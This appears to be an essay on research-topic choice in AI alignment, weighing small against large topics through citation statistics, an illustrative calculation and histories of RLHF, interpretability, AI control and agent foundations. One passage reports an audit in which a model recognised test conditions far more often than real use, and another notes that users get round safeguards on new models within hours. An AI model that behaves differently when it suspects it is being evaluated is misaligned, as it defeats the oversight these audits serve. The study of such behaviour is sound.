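The implications of Chu and Evans's results for alignment depend on how broadly its field is defined. The main conferences accept about 1,000 safety papers a year, which is at the bottom of the range Chu and Evans describe. For a field that size, their main estimate is a correlation of 0.25 between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024. Treating those papers as the field would imply a correlation of around 0.5. If the field is all of computer science, with some 200,000 papers a year, the correlation is above 0.7.

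Most of these differences would disappear after Chu and Evans's adjustments for time and subject. Who reads the work may matter more than its field. An alignment researcher can avoid a large conference's overloaded reviewers by posting on a forum with a small readership.

A small community can also be closed to new ideas for reasons other than overload. Transformer argues that alignment research is concentrated in a few clusters because its researchers and funders live in the same cities, share friends and often think alike.

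Even if alignment changes faster than the rest of AI, that wouldn't show its small topics change faster than its large ones. Interpretability and agent foundations share many readers and funders. The studies that compare topics mostly leave out the smallest ones. Sjögårde and Didegah set a minimum topic size that would exclude AI control if they counted only papers at the main conferences. The subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied were closer to the size of small alignment topics, but famous scientists had already shown that those subfields were worth working on.

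Citations are a worse guide to impact in alignment than in most fields, because the aim is to prevent something that hasn't happened. Unlike chemists, who can check whether a compound works, alignment researchers can't yet check whether a method will keep a much more capable AI system under control, so a method can stay popular for longer without being useful. Sparse autoencoders attracted dozens of researchers before the DeepMind team compared them properly with simpler methods.

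Alignment research also has less time to pay off than research in most fields. Papers that combine concepts in new ways take about eight years to overtake other papers in citations. The Google DeepMind team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility that AI will match human abilities by then. If there is a 50% chance that the decisive period ends within five years, an idea that nobody uses for eight years loses at least half of its expected value. Slow adoption matters more here than slow citation, since an AI company could use a method the day its staff read about it. But a topic that needs years of groundwork loses value in the same way, even if people read the results immediately.

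### What the numbers would imply together

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. It compares a topic with 10 researchers to one with 1,000, assumes both are equally valuable, and multiplies the small topic's advantage by the penalty for changing areas.

With returns proportional to N^0.75, a newcomer adds 3.2 times as much on the small topic. The raw hit rate for the largest pivots is 0.30 times the rate for the smallest, which cancels that advantage (3.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.95). Comparing papers by the same person gives a ratio of 0.45, which leaves a 1.4-fold advantage. The penalty for a typical move into a new broad field is about 40%, which leaves a 1.9-fold advantage.

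| Returns curve | No pivot | Typical change of broad field (0.6) | Largest pivot, same person (0.45) | Largest pivot, raw rates (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.75 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| N^0.5 | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| log N | 100 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Rising, then falling | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.075 |

The answer varies by a factor of about three across a row and by a factor of 400 down a column. We therefore most need to know the shape of the returns curve at around ten researchers, where the evidence is weakest. The penalty for pivoting is decisive only if returns diminish slowly.

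The multiplication is crude because the returns curves describe progress and the pivot ratios describe highly cited papers. It treats a 70% lower hit rate as 70% less progress. It also leaves out unpublished work. A third of the preprints with the largest pivots never became papers, and allowing for this would lower the 0.95 to about 0.63.

But the penalty may not last. If a researcher stays for ten years, works at 0.30 of their usual level for the first three and then recovers fully, they average 0.79 of that level, and the 0.95 becomes 2.5. Hill and colleagues didn't test whether people recover this way. Someone who expects only five useful years would have less time to benefit from a recovery.

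The answer depends just as directly on the topics' relative value. With logarithmic returns and the largest penalty, the small topic is still the better choice unless the large one is more than 30 times as valuable. With returns proportional to N^0.75 and the same penalty, the large topic is the better choice even if the two are equally valuable.

### Topics that grew and one that didn't

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a dramatic example of a small alignment topic that grew. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces it to a 2016 research agenda and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. AI companies adopted it widely, so the researchers who started early influenced how those companies build AI.

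It is harder to say how much they changed. Somebody would probably have developed a similar technique anyway, perhaps a few years later. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists two related methods for learning from people, from 2009 and 2014, and companies had a strong incentive to make their models follow instructions. People also disagree about how much the technique helps with safety. AE Studio says that it shapes a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model, and that users get round the safeguards on new models within hours.

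Interpretability grew more steadily. The genealogy dates the modern approach to work Chris Olah published in March 2020, a year when about 34 papers on the topic appeared. By 2026 AI companies were using its methods in safety audits. In one audit, Anthropic translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into readable text and found that the model recognised it was under test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real use.

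The first researchers helped make this possible by developing methods and attracting others, but they also had powerful backing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes a "misguided" surge of interest to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. If he is right about the cause, a researcher who starts on a small topic that no company backs can't expect the same growth.

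AI control had few papers in its early years but plenty of money. According to the genealogy, Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with it, received about $32 million from two funders between 2021 and 2023. Redwood formalised its control agenda only in 2023, so some of that money presumably paid for other work. Still, its researchers had colleagues and several years of security, which someone working alone on a neglected topic usually lacks.

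Agent foundations stayed small despite an early start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took it up in 2013, when it was central to a tiny field. In 2024 MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy. The genealogy suggests that donors lost interest in abstract theory once progress came from large neural networks. The problems may also have been too hard, or the theorists may have had too few ways to find out when they were wrong. A low paper count doesn't show which explanation is right or rule out that the theory will prove useful.

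MIRI's early work did make a difference by attracting researchers to the field. Transformer reports that many who are now prominent credit the writings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with bringing them in. He influenced the field more by persuading people that the problem existed than by solving the part of it that MIRI chose.

These cases, like Newman's datasets, are a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. The genealogy covers 18 directions that each had an organisation, funding or publications. An idea that two people tried for six months and abandoned probably isn't in it. Even agent foundations, the disappointing case, was prominent enough to have a history.

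Counting the missing failures could reverse the conclusion. For example, an early researcher might add 20 times as much as they would have on an established topic if the new topic takes off, and half as much if it doesn't. Entering early then adds about 2.5 times as much on average if one topic in ten takes off, but only about 0.7 times as much if one in a hundred does. The successful topics would look the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show whether entering early is better on average.

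Lists that people made before they knew the outcome, such as AE Studio's ten ideas from 2023, are more informative. One of the ten, self-other overlap, has since led to published research. Three of the ten relied on brain-computer interfaces, which AE Studio no longer mentions in its description of its alignment work. But ten ideas from one team are a very small sample, and three years is not long enough to judge a neglected topic with much confidence.
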